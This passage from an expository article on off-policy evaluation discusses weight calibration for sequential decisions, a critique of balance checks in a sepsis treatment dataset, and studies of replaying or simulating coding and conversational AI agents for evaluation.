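The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later outcomes count less. The condition requires the weight on visits to each kind of state and action to equal the weight that starts there plus the weight that arrives from earlier states.

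Ordinary balancing software can't solve this equation directly, because the bracket contains the next state. The correct weight depends only on the current state and action, but the software would give two records with the same state and action different weights if one customer then became angry and the other did not. Wang and colleagues therefore first estimate the average of the bracket for each state and action, and then balance those averages. They had medical monitoring data in mind, such as a diabetes dataset with six patients and thousands of decisions for each. Under their conditions, the estimate becomes accurate as the number of decisions grows, even if the number of patients does not.

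### Following a policy to the end

Some conversations end before anyone records an outcome, perhaps because the customer gives up. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study. *Improving Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Target Trial Emulation* (Limozin, Seaman and Su, 2026) calibrates weights for both treatment and dropout at every visit.

They start from ordinary inverse-propensity weights and adjust them to satisfy two sets of equations. The first set requires that, after weighting, patients who have followed a treatment plan through the current visit have the same covariate totals at that visit as patients who had followed it through the previous one. The second set requires the same balance between patients who remain in the study and those who were in it one visit earlier. These equations would also suit a deterministic AI policy, with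 "followed the plan" meaning that every logged action so far was the one the policy would have chosen.

In simulations with misspecified models, the calibrated weights reduced the error of an estimator that also models the outcome. In an example using data on women with HIV, the number of usable records fell quickly. Of 491 eligible women, 76 started the treatment, and only 29 were still taking it and under follow-up about two years later.

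### Does imbalance reveal hidden confounding?

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, checked balance in a dataset widely used to learn treatment policies for sepsis. At each step, doctors choose one of 25 actions, each pairing one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each patient has up to 18 four-hour steps. The researchers estimated propensities and compared the weighted covariates of patients who had received different sequences of doses.

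On held-out patients, weighting improved balance only for the first two steps, or the first four when the actions were just the five fluid doses. Clipped and self-normalised weights misleadingly seemed to keep balance throughout. The probability of any sequence becomes tiny over many steps, so clipping gives every record the same weight, and the weighted comparison becomes the unweighted one.

Spear and colleagues interpret imbalance as a sign of either a wrong propensity model or hidden confounding, though they allow that the measure itself may be inadequate. The first interpretation is sound, but a short calculation for a single action rules out the second. If $\pi_0(a\mid X)$ is the correct propensity given the recorded covariates, then

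$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[A=a]\,X}{\pi_0(a\mid X)}\right]=\mathbb E\left[X\,\frac{P(A=a\mid X)}{\pi_0(a\mid X)}\right]=\mathbb E[X].$$

The paper's appendix contains essentially the same derivation. The derivation doesn't use the assumption of no hidden confounding, so correct propensities balance the recorded covariates whether or not a hidden factor exists. For example, at the desk where agents avoided angry customers, the weights balanced the risk bands perfectly, but the estimate was still wrong.

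The argument for the other interpretation is that dropping a covariate from the propensity model makes the weights incorrect. That would show up as imbalance in the dropped covariate, but nobody can check the balance of an unrecorded factor. Spear and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that balance would measure only hidden confounding if the propensity model were flexible enough. But the calculation implies that such a model would balance the recorded covariates whether or not there is hidden confounding.

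A hidden factor can indirectly cause imbalance over several steps if the propensity model uses only the current state and earlier actions contain information about the factor. Adding the history to the model would remove this imbalance but not the confounding.

The comparison between sequences is also flawed because the study's derivation treats later states as if earlier doses had not affected them. Patients who receive more fluid should have different blood pressure at the next step. Similarly, 75% of requests at the desk were clear after a question and 50% without one, and correct weights preserve this difference because it is the effect of asking. A valid check compares patients before and after each new decision, as in Limozin and colleagues' equations.

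The cut-off is also too strict. The study divides each difference by its standard error and requires a result below 0.25. With perfect weights and enough records for a normal approximation, the result would average about 0.8 and would fall below 0.25 only a fifth of the time. The sepsis results therefore give good reason to distrust clipped weights in balance checks, but they provide little evidence about whether the data have hidden confounding.

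### When an agent changes course

Some routers now switch models in the middle of a task. Evaluators often test such routers by replaying logs, assuming that the rest of the task would have gone as recorded. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption in about 900 runs of a coding agent fixing real software bugs. Gonuguntla stopped a run partway, rebuilt the files as they were at that point and let a different model continue. In a control run, the original model continued from the same point.

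Switching models changed 61% to 94% of the later actions. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the replayed states still matched what really happened. Some of this was noise. After an early restart, the control runs matched only 27% of the time for one of the two models and 74% for the other, so the effect of switching is much clearer for the second model.

Gonuguntla also used the new model's own logged run on each task to predict whether the switched run would succeed. In five cases, either the prediction or the actual result was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Predicting failure every time would have been right in two of them. This is weak evidence about outcomes because the agents were small models that solved at most 3% of the tasks. The evidence that actions diverge is much stronger, although more capable agents might diverge less.

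Weighting the logs would not easily fix this. Even if two models had a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, they would agree on all 50 steps in only 0.5% of runs. Gonuguntla adds that an agent's actions are free text, so the logging model gives almost no probability to most of what another model would do. State-action balancing needs similar states rather than identical histories, but a coding agent's state includes every file it has edited, and such states rarely recur.

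Evaluators can restart a software task from the middle in a sandbox, but they can't repeat a conversation with the same customer. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train a simulator on logged interactions instead. The new agent acts, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and the two alternate until the task ends. Liu and colleagues report accurate rankings of agents on several benchmarks.

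The simulator avoids weights that grow exponentially with the number of steps, but it must correctly predict how the environment would respond to the new agent. Like any outcome model, it is least reliable where the log has few similar cases, and its errors at one step can carry over to the next.
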